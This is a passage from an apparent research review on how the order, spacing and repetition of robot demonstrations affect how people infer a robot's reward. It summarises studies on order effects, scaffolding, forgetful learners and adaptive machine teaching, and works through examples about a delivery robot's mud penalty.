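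### How a small set of guesses can lose the right one

Suppose a learner uses a particle filter and starts with the guesses 1, 3, 5 and 7. After each demonstration, the learner refills the four places by drawing at random from the guesses that survived. If A comes first, each draw has a two-thirds chance of missing 3, and all four miss it about 20% of the time. If B comes first, the chance of losing 3 is about 6%. Because the learner never adds new guesses, a lost guess can't return, so this learner should see the more informative demonstration, B, first. With twenty places instead of four, the risk is negligible in either order.

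*Exploring the Influence of Particle Filter Parameters on Order Effects* (Abbott and Griffiths, 2011) examined how such details affect a simulated learner. It used the task from two earlier experiments, in which people saw 80 cases, each showing whether someone had eaten a plant and whether they had an allergic reaction. Half of the cases suggested that the plant caused the reaction and half suggested that it prevented it, and the two halves canceled out. People then rated the plant's effect from −100 (prevents the reaction) to 100 (causes it).

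| Experiment | When people gave ratings | Mean rating, causing half first | Mean rating, preventing half first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and Ahn (2001) | At the end | 17.67 | −5.50 |
| Collins and Shanks (2002) | After every 10 cases | −23.3 | 58.4 |

People who answered only at the end leaned towards the evidence they had seen first, a primacy effect. People who answered every 10 cases saw the same cases but leaned towards the evidence they had seen last, a recency effect.

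Each particle in the simulations was a guess about how strongly the plant caused or prevented the reaction. Abbott and Griffiths compared four versions of the filter, with 1 to 1,000 particles and 500 runs each. The first only reweighted its particles and showed no order effect. The second redrew them after every case and showed strong primacy, because the first half of the cases eliminated nearly all the particles that the second half would have supported. The third redrew only when a few particles held most of the weight, and it showed primacy with few particles but almost none with many. The fourth also made small random changes to the particles after redrawing, which restored some variety and led to recency.

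Abbott and Griffiths had the filter redraw and vary its particles every 10 cases to match the ratings people gave at those points, on the idea that a question makes people think again. This explanation is plausible, but they chose the settings to fit results they already knew and did not test them on new participants. The plant cases were also designed to conflict, while demonstrations by a robot with a fixed reward never do, so order may matter less for robot demonstrations. Still, asking people for a guess after every few demonstrations could give the latest ones more influence.

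Earlier work with particle filters, including Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro's, focused on primacy. In one experiment on primacy, Anderson and Matessa gave 40 people 16 items with four features in one of two orders. The first eight items emphasized either the first two features or the last two. People then divided all 16 items into two groups, and 25 of the 40 used a feature that their early items had emphasized. If people had picked one of the four features at random, 25 or more would have done this about 8% of the time, so the evidence is modest.

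A simulated learner with one particle, which never revises how it grouped earlier items, shows the same effect in 63% of runs. With 100 particles, this falls to 52%, which is close to no effect. A learner that always puts a new item in the most probable group, instead of drawing a group at random, shows the effect every time. The single-particle learner therefore comes closest to people's behavior, though 40 participants are too few to rule out a learner with a few particles.

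### The same examples, different concepts

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) found a much larger effect of order in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*. In four experiments with 570 people, an egg with stripes and spots touched a stick and changed the stick's number of segments. In the first experiment, the new number of segments was the old number times the number of stripes, minus the number of spots. People saw three examples, wrote down a rule and predicted the outcome for eight new pairs of eggs and sticks. They then saw three more examples and did the same.

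One group saw three examples in which only the stripes mattered, then three that also involved spots. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order. The figures below combine the results of the first experiment with those of a second one that swapped the roles of stripes and spots.

| After all six examples | Simple examples first | Complex examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the true rule | 37.8% | 6% |
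| Predictions that matched the true rule | 44.7% | 22.6% |

Most people who saw the complex examples first wrote complicated rules after the first three examples. One participant's rule had separate cases for more stripes than spots, equal numbers, and fewer stripes than spots. Half of the people with complicated rules kept them or made them more elaborate after seeing the simple examples. Among those who saw the simple examples first and worked out from the first three that one feature multiplies, 79% went on to find the whole rule.

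Zhao and colleagues explain this with a model of a learner who stores useful pieces of earlier guesses and reuses them. Once the learner has stored "stripes multiply segments" as a single piece, they need only one more step to reach the full rule. A model that cannot store such pieces, similar to that of Goodman and colleagues, usually found the true rule in either order, so it did not reproduce the effect.

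The other two experiments only partly support the explanation. Some people saw examples about multiplying before examples about subtracting, and others saw the reverse order. If people reused their first idea as a single piece, those who saw subtraction first should have subtracted the spots before multiplying, but only five people stated that rule. The reverse order did make the original rule harder to find. It was stated by 8.7% of people in that order, compared with 25.4% when multiplication came first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people prefer to add separate effects together, and that some went back to the first examples after seeing the later ones.

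Participants could go back to earlier examples because all six stayed on the screen, so forgetting cannot explain why order mattered so much. Leaving demonstration A visible while B plays would help a learner who can't remember A, but it may not help someone who has already come up with a complicated explanation for A. Order could matter less for robot demonstrations, because participants in robot studies usually know the features and need to learn only the weights, while the people in this task had to invent the form of the rule.

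### From easy to hard with robots

Teachers often start with easy examples and add difficulty gradually, which educators call scaffolding. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a procedure for a robot's demonstrations:

1. Choose the smallest set of demonstrations that conveys as much about the reward weights as possible, using the method of Brown and Niekum. These come last.
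2. For every other possible demonstration, calculate how large a range of weights it leaves possible. A large range means that the demonstration conveys little and should be easy to understand.
3. Sort the demonstrations into six clusters by this range and pick candidates from every other cluster, so that consecutive ones differ clearly in difficulty.
4. Among the candidates, prefer scenes that resemble the previous one and contain little clutter.
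5. Show the result from the largest range to the smallest.

Lee and colleagues tested the order with 108 people, who learned about three grid worlds from five demonstrations each. One third saw the demonstrations from easy to hard, one third from hard to easy, and one third saw only hard ones. Everyone then predicted the robot's path in new environments. The table gives the share of optimal answers.

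| Demonstrations | Easy tests | Medium tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Only hard | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

People who saw the demonstrations from hard to easy scored the same on easy and medium tests as people who saw them from easy to hard, and nearly the same overall. The only significant difference was on the hard tests, where people who saw only hard demonstrations did better (p = 0.05). This result reflects which demonstrations people saw, not their order. They could have done better by copying the demonstrations, since hard demonstrations look more like hard tests.

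Order could still matter even though the scores are equal. In the mud example, the same share of memoryless learners guess the reward correctly after A then B as after B then A, but the rest make opposite mistakes, which an average of correct answers would hide. A better test would show A and B in both orders and then ask about detours of 2 and 4 steps. A third of memoryless learners should get the 2-step question wrong after A then B, and a third should get the 4-step question wrong after B then A. People who remember both demonstrations should make neither mistake.

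The demonstrations may also not have gone from easy to hard. Lee and colleagues point out that their measure rates each demonstration as if the viewer had seen nothing before, so it ignores whether the robot's behavior is surprising. It also relies on the standard one-action alternatives, which people may not have in mind.

What comes directly before a demonstration may matter more than the overall direction. Half of the participants saw simple scenes that resembled the one before, and the other half saw cluttered scenes that differed from it. On hard tests, 45% of the first group's answers were optimal, compared with 31% of the second group's (p < 0.001), but the study cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of simplicity. Similar scenes can also confuse people who cannot rewatch them, as some participants took two similar environments for the same one and thought the robot had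 behaved differently in it.

### Small steps or the most informative example first

Lee and colleagues (2022) compared a gradual sequence with a greedy one, which always shows the demonstration that would most shrink the range of weights the viewer could still believe in. Both sequences had the same number of demonstrations and left the same range of weights at the end. The analysis covered 212 people, who could rewatch the demonstrations.

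The gradual sequence led to better scores on easy tests (0.90 compared with 0.83), and the greedy sequence led to better scores on hard tests (0.44 compared with 0.37). Overall scores did not differ significantly. People also found the greedy sequence more tiring and rewatched its demonstrations slightly more often. Because the two sequences contained different demonstrations, the study does not isolate the effect of order.

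Half of each group saw a version that introduced the features in stages, for instance mud against steps, then recharging against steps, then all three together. Staging made no significant difference on average, but it significantly raised scores on easy tests for the greedy sequence. People who saw the greedy sequence without stages scored 0.75 on these tests, while the other three groups scored between 0.88 and 0.91. The loss on easy tests therefore came from making large jumps with all the features at once. With stages, the greedy sequence also had the highest score on hard tests, 0.45, though its lead was not statistically significant.

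For some learners, splitting the evidence across several demonstrations doesn't reduce the effort of finding a new guess. Suppose only one guess in 100 fits all the evidence, and a learner who needs a new guess draws from the full set until one fits everything seen so far. If a single demonstration conveys all the evidence, 99% of learners have to search, and they need 100 draws on average, which comes to 99 draws per person. Now suppose two demonstrations each cut the possibilities to a tenth. After the first, 90% of learners have to search, and they need 10 draws on average. After the second, 90% have to search, and they need 100 on average. The total is 9 + 90, which is also 99 draws per person.

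If the learner can instead start the second search from the guesses that fit the first demonstration, that search takes only 10 draws on average, and the total falls to 18. Small steps save effort only when people build on what they have already worked out, as the learners in the egg task seem to do.

The table shows which sequence each kind of learner favors.

| Learner | Better sequence | Reason |
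|---|---|---|
| Full-posterior learner, or a group following Win-Stay, Lose-Sample | Either, but most informative first if people may leave early | Order does not change the final result |
| Memoryless learner | Neither in general | The last demonstration decides which mistakes remain |
| Particle filter with few guesses and no new ones | Most informative first | The learner is less likely to lose the true guess early |
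| Local-edit learner, one feature | Either | Each limit moves the guess towards the truth without overshooting |
| Local-edit learner, several features | Simple to complex | A mixed demonstration can change the wrong weight |
| Learner who reuses parts of earlier guesses | Simple to complex | Early ideas become parts of later ones |

Lee and colleagues' 2022 sequence helped people with the later concepts but hurt them on the earlier ones, so they suspected it had gone too quickly past the early lessons. By 2024, they had moved to a method with smaller steps, which conveys one limit at a time, A then B. The new method also added tests and feedback, so we can't tell from its results how much the order contributed. Narayan kept the sequence fixed and varied only the type of practice question, so that work doesn't measure the effect of order either.

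Until someone compares orders directly, a reasonable plan is to group the demonstrations by feature and show those that mix several features later. Within a feature, the teacher can choose which limit to show last based on which mistake would be more harmful. For the delivery robot, the teacher would show A and then B if people are in more danger when they overestimate how far it will go to avoid mud.

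## Deciding what to repeat

A company has shown visitors demonstration A and then B, and has time to repeat one. The repeat wouldn't help full-posterior learners who noticed everything, since they have already ruled out every guess that conflicts with either demonstration. It also wouldn't help learners who follow Win-Stay, Lose-Sample exactly, because each of them already holds a guess that fits both.

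Other viewers may need to see a demonstration again because they have forgotten it, misread it, or since moved to a guess that it contradicts. The best time to repeat it depends on the reason.

### Returning to a demonstration after the guess has changed

After A then B, two thirds of memoryless learners hold the true penalty of 3 and the rest hold 1. Showing B again changes nothing, because both guesses fit it. Showing A again contradicts the guess of 1. The people who held it draw from 3, 5 and 7, and a third of them reach 3, so the share who are right becomes

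$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac79.$$

The company does better if it plans for three showings from the start and uses B twice. After B then A, two thirds of people hold 3 and the rest hold 5 or 7. A second showing of B makes those at 5 and 7 choose between 1 and 3. Half of them choose 3, so 5/6 of all the people are then right.

A repeated demonstration helps only if a different one comes between the two showings. An immediate repeat doesn't change these learners' guesses, because their guess always fits the demonstration they have just seen. The sequences A-A-B and A-B-B therefore leave two thirds of learners at the true penalty, the same as A-B.

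Showing A-B-A-B brings 8/9 of the group to 3. Each pair cuts the share who are still wrong to a third of what it was, so after $k$ pairs that share is $(1/3)^k$.

Nobody who reaches 3 ever leaves it, because the robot's behavior always fits its true reward. But suppose that at every showing, 5% of the people who hold 3 wrongly think the demonstration contradicts it and draw again from the guesses that fit. The share who are right then levels off at 93% to 94%, however often the company repeats the pair.

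Repeats also can't help when the wrong guess fits every demonstration in the set. In the earlier example with mud and sand, some local-edit learners ended up with a penalty of 5 for sand, although the true penalty was 3. Both demonstrations fit their guess, so they need a new demonstration that puts an upper limit on the penalty for sand.

### Forgetting and overlooking

Forgetting a demonstration does no harm until the viewer has to find a new guess. Suppose people remember the last two demonstrations, and the company shows A, then two demonstrations about recharging, then B. By then they have forgotten A, and a third of the group ends up at 1. Repeating A just before or just after B would bring everyone to 3. For memoryless learners, only the repeat after B helps, so repeating A then is safer when the teacher doesn't know how much people remember.

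Viewers may also overlook a conflict between a demonstration and their guess. Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2016), in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, estimated how often this happens from people's answers in two concept-learning tasks. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, list the estimates, which range from 14% to 34% depending on the task and the assumed type of learner. The highest estimate is for a learner assumed to have perfect memory. Brückner and Nioche suspect that this assumption inflated the estimate, because forgetting an example can look like overlooking it.

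The table shows the share of people whose final guess is the true penalty for mud. In the last two columns, people overlook 15% of the conflicts between a demonstration and their guess. The people in the last column follow Win-Stay, Lose-Sample and remember every demonstration.

| Sequence | Memoryless, notice every conflict | Memoryless, overlook 15% | Full memory, overlook 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
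| A-B | 67% | 59% | 87% |
| A-A-B | 67% | 61% | 89% |
| A-B-B | 67% | 63% | 95% |
| A-B-A | 78% | 68% | 90% |
| B-A-B | 83% | 74% | 92% |
| A-B-A-B | 89% | 80% | 98% |

With three showings, repeating B immediately is best for people who remember well but sometimes overlook conflicts. B-A-B is best for memoryless learners, whether or not they overlook conflicts. A teacher who doesn't know which kind of viewer to expect should probably choose B-A-B. Compared with the immediate repeat, it is 3 points worse for people who remember well but sometimes overlook conflicts (last column) and 11 points better for the memoryless learners in the middle column.

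The calculation assumes that a second look gives a fresh chance of noticing. If people misread a scene because it is cluttered, they may well misread it again, so a simpler scene with the same detour would be a better repeat.

### Planning for a learner who forgets

Rafferty and colleagues built a teacher that decides for itself when to show more examples. They treated teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner can't see the state it is trying to change. Here the hidden state is the learner's current guess. The teacher can show an example, ask a question, or ask a question and then give the answer. It chooses as follows:

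1. Keep a probability for every state the learner might be in.
2. Pick a handful of possible next activities at random.
3. For each one, simulate how the learner might respond, and look one or two activities further ahead in the same way.
4. Add up the time these activities take. Then add an estimate of the time still needed, which is the probability that the learner is still wrong, multiplied by ten times the length of the shortest activity.
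5. Carry out the activity with the lowest total and update the probabilities.

The simulated response depends on the kind of learner the teacher assumes. Rafferty and colleagues compared a memoryless learner, a learner who holds a single guess and remembers the last two examples, and a learner who keeps a full posterior over the possible guesses.

In the first task, people had to work out which of six letters stood for which number from 0 to 5, using equations such as D + F = 5. There are 720 possible assignments but only 15 different pairs of letters to add. In the second task, people had to find the rule behind a set of numbers between 1 and 100, such as multiples of 7 or the range from 64 to 83. In both tasks, people learned faster with planned teaching than with a baseline.

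Some of the planners' advantage over random teaching may come from avoiding a slow activity rather than from choosing better examples. In the letter task, a question followed by its answer took 12 seconds, while an example took 7. The planners never used the slower activity, but a random teacher used it a third of the time. Rafferty and colleagues therefore added a second random teacher that avoided it.

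Brückner and Nioche repeated the simulations, without human participants. The table gives their results for memoryless learners in the letter task, with 50 runs per teacher. A run counted as a failure if the learner had not found the answer after 120 activities.

| Teacher | Median time | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 minutes | 50% |
| Always shows the most informative example | 8 minutes | 32% |
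| Plans for a memoryless learner | 5 minutes | 22% |
| Plans for a learner who remembers two examples | 8 minutes | 18% |
| Plans for a full-posterior learner | 13 minutes | 96% |

The last teacher did so badly because after the first dozen activities it only asked questions, which were the quickest activity but gave the learner no new evidence. The opposite mistake, planning for a memoryless learner when the learner remembered more, added little time: none when the learner had the full posterior, and about 20 seconds when the learner remembered two examples.

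These results are less settled than they look in the table. When the teacher planned for a memoryless learner and the learner was in fact memoryless, teaching took about 13.5 minutes in the original simulations, not 5. In the number task, the planners had no clear advantage over always showing the most informative example. Brückner and Nioche also doubt that people are truly memoryless, because the human participants mostly learned the concepts, while the simulated learners often failed.

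### How far apart to space the repeats

*Teaching Randomized Learners with Feedback* (Balbach and Zeugmann, 2011) analyzes learners between no memory and full memory. The learner holds one guess and remembers the last $\mu$ examples. When an example contradicts the guess, the learner picks another at random from those that fit everything in memory. With $\mu = 1$ this is the memoryless learner, and with unlimited memory and equally likely guesses it is the strict version of Win-Stay, Lose-Sample.

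This learner's guess always fits every example still in memory, so repeating one of those examples can't change the guess. Balbach and Zeugmann conclude that a teacher who can't see the guess should wait as long as possible before repeating an example. The simplest way is to cycle through all the examples in a fixed order.

One of their test cases translates easily to robots. Suppose a robot avoids none of 16 kinds of ground, but the learner thinks it may avoid exactly one. Each demonstration shows the robot crossing one kind of ground, and contradicts only the guess that it avoids that kind. Cycling through the demonstrations takes 121 showings on average for a memoryless learner, and 13.6 for a learner who remembers all 16. Most of the 121 are wasted because they don't contradict the learner's current guess. A teacher who could see the memoryless learner's guess would need only 16 showings.

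Teaching time depends on more than the length of the gap. In another case, three endless sequences made from the same four examples had average teaching times ranging from 28.0 to 34.2 examples. Two of those sequences were the same cycle started at different points.

Balbach and Zeugmann also prove that a teacher can be sure of success after a fixed number of examples if and only if the learner remembers at least as many examples as the smallest set that identifies the concept. For mud, A and B form such a set, so a memory of two is enough. With a memory of one, repeating A and B makes the error as small as the teacher likes but never zero. The scene that combines both patches of mud avoids this problem because it identifies the penalty on its own.

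Real memory fades instead of stopping at a fixed number of examples. Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, use a model in which the probability of recalling an item $t$ steps after its last showing is

$$2^{-t/h}, \qquad h = 2^{\,a n_+ + b n_- + c}.$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps after which the probability has fallen to one half, $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the learner's correct and incorrect answers about the item, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ describe how hard the item is. The values chosen for difficult items are $a = 3$, $b = 1.5$ and $c = 0$. One correct answer gives $h = 8$ and two give $h = 64$, while one wrong answer gives only 2.8. Under this model, the learner should therefore see an item again soon after a mistake and at increasingly long intervals after correct answers.

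Their program shows whichever item would most raise average recall over the whole session. They tested it with flashcards for German words and for animal species. Each person studied 15 items over 40 showings and took a quiz before and after the session. The table gives the average increase in the share of items they got right.

| Task | People | Hunziker and colleagues' program | Least-remembered item first | Fixed cycle | Random |
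|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German words | 80 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Animal species | 320 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The program beat the fixed cycle in both tasks (p = 0.02 for German words and p < 0.0001 for animals). Its lead over showing the least-remembered item first was significant only for animals (p = 0.002, compared with 0.07 for words). These tests treat all 15 answers from one person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The sessions lasted about 25 minutes with the quiz at the end, so the results are weak evidence of what people would remember a week later.

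Hunziker and colleagues never showed the same card twice in a row, because people would have copied the answer from the previous screen. A robot teacher has the same problem if it asks for a prediction right after a demonstration in a similar scene.

Someone who forgets a German word has lost what its flashcard was meant to teach, but someone who forgets demonstration A may still have the right guess about the penalty for mud. A schedule based only on recall would repeat A unnecessarily for this person. It would also skip A for someone who can describe the detour perfectly but never noticed that it conflicts with their guess.

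### Early and late lessons about a robot

The closest evidence from robots is the 2022 comparison of gradual and greedy sequences, which Lee and colleagues later summarized as a gain on late concepts and a loss on early ones. The study can't establish whether people forgot the early concepts or never understood them, because all the test questions came after the last demonstration. The analysis also sorted the questions by difficulty, not by when the relevant demonstration had appeared.

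Lee and colleagues also let participants rewatch any demonstration before the test, to reduce the effect of limited memory. Participants seldom did, watching each demonstration 1.23 times on average in the greedy sequence and 1.15 times in the gradual one. We would expect this from single-guess learners, who have no reason to go back if their guess fits what they have just seen, but people who had understood everything would behave the same way. Either way, a replay button is probably a poor substitute for planned repeats.

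Single-guess learners could also lose an early lesson without ordinary forgetting. Suppose each memoryless learner's guess covers both mud and recharging, and the learner replaces the whole guess when any part of it fails. After A then B, 67% are right about mud. A demonstration about recharging then contradicts half of the group, regardless of what they think about mud. These people draw a complete new guess and check it only against the recharging demonstration, so only a quarter of them get the penalty for mud right. Across the whole group, the share who are right about mud falls to 46%. A learner who changed only the recharging part would keep the lesson about mud.

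A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the same questions about mud after the mud lesson and again at the end. People who are wrong both times never learned the lesson. If others are right at first but wrong at the end, the researcher can check whether most of them had to change their minds about recharging. If so, their new guess probably replaced what they had learned about mud.

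Methods other than repetition may also help people remember a lesson. Narayan found that people retained a robot's policy better over time when they explained their predictions and looked at examples of incorrect behavior.

### Choosing between a repeat and a new demonstration

Every repeat takes time that the company could spend on something new. For single-guess learners, a rough measure of what a demonstration is worth at a given moment is

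$$\frac{\text{share of people whose guess it contradicts} \times \text{chance that their next guess is right}}{\text{time it takes}}.$$

This formula doesn't depend on whether a demonstration is new. After A then B, repeating A contradicts the guesses of a third of memoryless learners, and a third of those learners then find the true penalty, a gain of 11 percentage points. Demonstration C, which contradicts only the guess of 7, would be new to the learners but would gain nothing.

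Demonstrating a feature that the company hasn't covered yet may be worth more than a repeat. Suppose a first demonstration about recharging takes 20 seconds and brings another 25% of viewers to the right value for recharging, while repeating A takes 10 seconds. The new demonstration gains 1.25 percentage points per second and the repeat gains 1.1, so recharging should come first if mistakes about the two features are equally harmful. After A-B-A-B, one more showing of A would gain less than 4 points, so almost any useful demonstration of a new feature would be worth more.

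The company can't measure these shares without asking people, but it can follow a simple plan:

1. Show every demonstration in the set once before repeating any of them.
2. Go through the set again in the same order, so that other demonstrations separate two showings of the same one. This also brings back early features after the later ones.
3. If there is time for only one repeat within a feature, begin and end with the demonstration that contradicts the most guesses. For mud, this means B-A-B.
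4. Replay a demonstration immediately only if viewers seem to have missed something in it.
5. Stop when a new demonstration would gain more per second than the next repeat.

Safety can override the third step. After B-A-B, one memoryless learner in six guesses a penalty that is too low, while after A-B-A, two in nine guess one that is too high. If underestimating the penalty is much more dangerous, the company should end with A, even though more learners will then be wrong.

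One full extra round is a reasonable default when nobody knows how well the viewers remember. For memoryless learners, it cuts the share who are wrong about mud from a third to a ninth. Viewers who remember everything and overlook nothing lose only the time it takes to watch two more demonstrations.

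## Finding and correcting a wrong early guess

Someone who has seen only demonstration A decides that the penalty for mud is 7 and starts work near the delivery robot. Most of what the robot does will match this guess. It avoids mud when the detour adds 2 steps and crosses when the detour adds 8, as it would if the penalty were 7. A person who holds one guess at a time has no reason to give it up until the robot does something that contradicts it.

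When the true penalty is 3, a detour of $d$ extra steps contradicts a guess $g$ only if $d$ lies between $g$ and 3. If only one mud patch in twenty has a 4-step detour, a person who guesses 5 will watch the robot handle twenty patches on average before seeing a conflict. A teacher who knows the guess can show that case immediately.

Guesses close to the truth are the hardest to expose, but they do the least harm. A guess of 3.5 would give a wrong prediction only where the detour adds between 3 and 3.5 steps, which never happens if the robot moves in whole steps. Whenever a wrong guess leads to a wrong prediction somewhere, the teacher can correct the guess by showing what the robot does there.

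Theories of teaching often assume that a learner keeps its current guess as long as new examples fit it. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) require this in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* to prevent the teacher and learner from using examples as a secret code instead of as evidence.

In pilot tests, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A teacher who asks people which demonstrations helped could therefore choose ones that fail to correct wrong guesses.

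### Asking before showing

How many demonstrations an adaptive teacher saves depends on how hard it is to find out the learner's guess. Suppose local-edit learners, who move to the nearest guess that fits, start in equal numbers at guesses 1, 3, 5 and 7. The fixed sequence of A and B brings them all to 3 in two demonstrations. A teacher who already knows each learner's guess shows A to those at 1, B to those at 5 or 7, and nothing to those at 3, for an average of 0.75 demonstrations per learner.

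A teacher who doesn't know the guess can ask for predictions. Without feedback on the answers, the procedure is:

1. Ask what the robot will do when the detour adds 4 steps. People at 5 and 7 predict the detour, and people at 1 and 3 predict that it will cross.
2. Show B to those who predicted the detour. They move to 3, and their lesson ends.
3. Ask the others about a detour of 2 steps. People at 3 predict the detour, and their lesson ends. People at 1 predict that the robot will cross.
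4. Show A to those who predicted crossing. They move to 3.

If the teacher immediately corrects a wrong answer by showing the robot's real path, the correction also serves as a demonstration. People who get the 4-step question wrong see what B would have shown them, and those who get the 2-step question wrong see what A would have shown them. In the table, each question counts as one interaction, with or without a correction, and so does each separate demonstration.

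| First guess | Fixed sequence | Teacher knows the guess | Questions without feedback | Questions with wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Questions without feedback take longer than the fixed sequence. The teacher could skip the 2-step question and show A to everyone who predicted crossing, which would lower the average to 2. No lower average is possible, because after a single question or demonstration the teacher can't be sure that any particular person holds 3.

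With corrections, the average number of interactions is 2 minus the share of people who get the opening question wrong. Half the group gets the 4-step question wrong, so opening with it saves half an interaction. Opening with the 2-step question would save only a quarter of an interaction, because only people whose guess is 1 get it wrong. So the teacher should begin with the question that the most people are likely to get wrong.

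The saving in time may be smaller, or negative, because answering takes longer than watching. In Rafferty and colleagues' letter task, a question with its answer took 12 seconds and an example took 7. At those speeds, 1.5 corrected questions take 18 seconds and two demonstrations take 14. The questions save time only if each takes less than a third longer than a demonstration. They also have an advantage that Lee and colleagues rely on, since research on the testing effect suggests that people learn more when a lesson includes tests.

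### When it pays to watch the learner

Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, asked how much a teacher gains by seeing the learner's guess after every example. Their learner remembers which guesses still fit all the examples and moves to the one it prefers. They compared how many examples two teachers need in the worst case. Both teachers know the learner's starting guess, but only one sees its later guesses.

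If the learner's preferences among guesses don't depend on its current guess, seeing that guess gives the teacher no worst-case advantage. Suppose that after every demonstration, the learner draws a new guess from all the guesses that still fit. As long as 1 or 5 remains possible, the learner might draw it, whatever it guessed before. The teacher must therefore rule out every wrong guess the learner might choose, and can list the demonstrations that do so before the lesson starts. For mud, these are A and B.

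A learner who follows Win-Stay, Lose-Sample keeps their current guess when a demonstration fits it, so their next guess depends on the current one. For mud, a teacher who can see each guess helps this learner on average, but not in the worst case. The table compares the fixed sequence with a teacher who sees the guess at every point and shows A or B only when it contradicts that guess.

| Learner | Share right after A and B | Average demonstrations if the teacher sees every guess | Most it can take |
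|---|---|---|---|
| Local-edit learner | All | 0.75 | 1 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Sample | All | 1.17 | 2 |
| Memoryless learner | Two thirds | 1.75 | No limit |

When learners are memoryless, seeing their guesses mainly helps the teacher know when to stop. The teacher can continue until each person reaches 3 and still use fewer than two demonstrations on average.

According to Chen and colleagues, watching the learner's later guesses can help only if two conditions hold. The learner's preferences must depend on the current guess, and there must be ties, so that the teacher can't predict which of several equally attractive guesses the learner will choose. The mud example has no ties for local-edit learners, because everyone who drops 1, 5 or 7 after A or B moves to 3, so the whole saving comes from knowing their first guess.

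Ties appear once there are two features. In the earlier example with mud and sand, a learner could explain a 6-step detour around both by raising either penalty. If the teacher sees that the learner raised the penalty for sand too far, the next demonstration can put an upper limit on it. A learner who raised the penalty for mud doesn't need that demonstration.

Chen and colleagues use a task about rectangles to show how much a teacher can gain by seeing the learner's current guess. The learner guesses one or two rectangles on a grid, and each example reveals whether one cell lies inside the true shape. Suppose the true shape is a single rectangle, and the learner has guessed it correctly but added a second one, a strip of 15 cells. The teacher reveals that the strip's middle cell lies outside the true shape. The learner makes the smallest possible change by moving one end of the strip inwards,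 leaving the 7 cells on one side of the middle. A teacher who sees which side is left can reveal its middle cell next and continue in the same way, shrinking the strip to 3 cells, then 1, then none, for a total of four examples. A teacher who can't see the strip may have to reveal all 15 cells.

The gain is smaller in the other task, where each guess is a point on a grid and each example rules out one point. The learner moves to the nearest remaining point and prefers larger coordinates when several are equally near. Leading this learner from (2, 2) to (7, 7) takes at most 15 examples if the teacher watches the learner and at least 20 otherwise.

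Mansouri and colleagues later placed these learners in a more general framework. They found that learners can need fewer examples than the best known guarantee for examples chosen in advance when their preferences depend on both the current guess and the guesses that still fit. But they designed those preferences to make teaching easy, so we can't infer from this result how quickly anyone could teach people.

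### Going through an intermediate target

Chen and colleagues suggest that the teacher choose the next demonstration by counting the remaining guesses that the learner likes at least as much as the true one, including the true one itself. The teacher picks the demonstration that leaves the smallest count. For a local-edit learner whose current guess is 5, the count starts at three, because it includes 5, the true guess 3, and 7, which is as close to 5 as 3 is. Demonstration A leaves the count at three. Demonstration C, where the robot crosses instead of taking a 6-step detour, rules out 7 and lowers the count to two. Demonstration B moves the learner to 3 and lowers the count to one, so the teacher shows B.

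Under this rule, the teacher plans only one example ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that the rule comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible teacher if no intermediate guess offers a shortcut to the correct one and the available examples are fine-grained enough to rule out a few guesses without ruling out others. The rule can do badly when these conditions fail, so Chen and colleagues propose leading the learner through intermediate targets in those cases.

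For instance, a learner may have drawn two rectangles when there is only one. One is in roughly the right place but has the wrong edges, and the other shouldn't exist. The teacher first tries to get the learner to drop the extra rectangle, and then corrects the edges of the remaining one.

A teacher could first correct a person's guess about what a robot avoids, and then correct the size of the penalties. Suppose someone thinks the robot avoids mud and gravel, but it avoids only mud, and they also have the wrong penalty for mud. The teacher can show the robot crossing gravel until the person stops thinking it avoids gravel, and then work on the mud penalty. If a demonstration included both mud and gravel, the person could change either their belief about gravel or their estimate of the mud penalty.

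In simulations with rectangles, a teacher who used intermediate targets needed fewer examples than teachers who chose theirs in advance. The gain was largest when the learner's first guess was two rectangles and the correct answer was one, and it grew with the size of the grid. Chen and colleagues also simulated learners who sometimes jumped to a random guess that fit the examples. Even when learners did this 90% of the time, the adaptive teacher did much better than one who ruled out as many guesses as possible with each example.

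### Teaching people with rectangles

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people make small edits. They had 215 people on Mechanical Turk draw one or two rectangles that contained all the green cells on a grid and none of the blue ones. The program then added or removed colored cells, and participants adjusted their drawing or drew a new one. Each person did this ten times.

People tended to leave a rectangle alone if it still fit, and to move it only a little if it didn't. They also tended to keep the same number of rectangles. When either one or two rectangles would have fit both before and after the change, people kept their number in 81% of trials if the cells came from one rectangle and in 68% if the cells came from two. But when the cells came from two rectangles, people who had started with one switched to two about half the time, although one would still have fit.

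The drawing program may have encouraged small edits, because dragging the edges of an earlier rectangle was less work than starting again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results towards the rule their teacher assumes, and they suggest making people redraw everything at every step. In a similar test by Bramley and colleagues, people drew networks of arrows and made larger changes when their previous drawing disappeared.

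Another 200 people took part in the teaching experiment. Each started with one or two rectangles on a grid of 64 cells and adjusted them as the teacher revealed cells one at a time. The lesson ended when they reached the true shape or when the teacher had revealed 60% of the cells. The adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples than either a teacher that chose cells at random or one that ruled out as many possible shapes as it could with each cell. Most of the advantage came from lessons that started with two rectangles when the target was only one. When the target was two rectangles, the teacher that ruled out the most shapes did nearly as well as the adaptive one.

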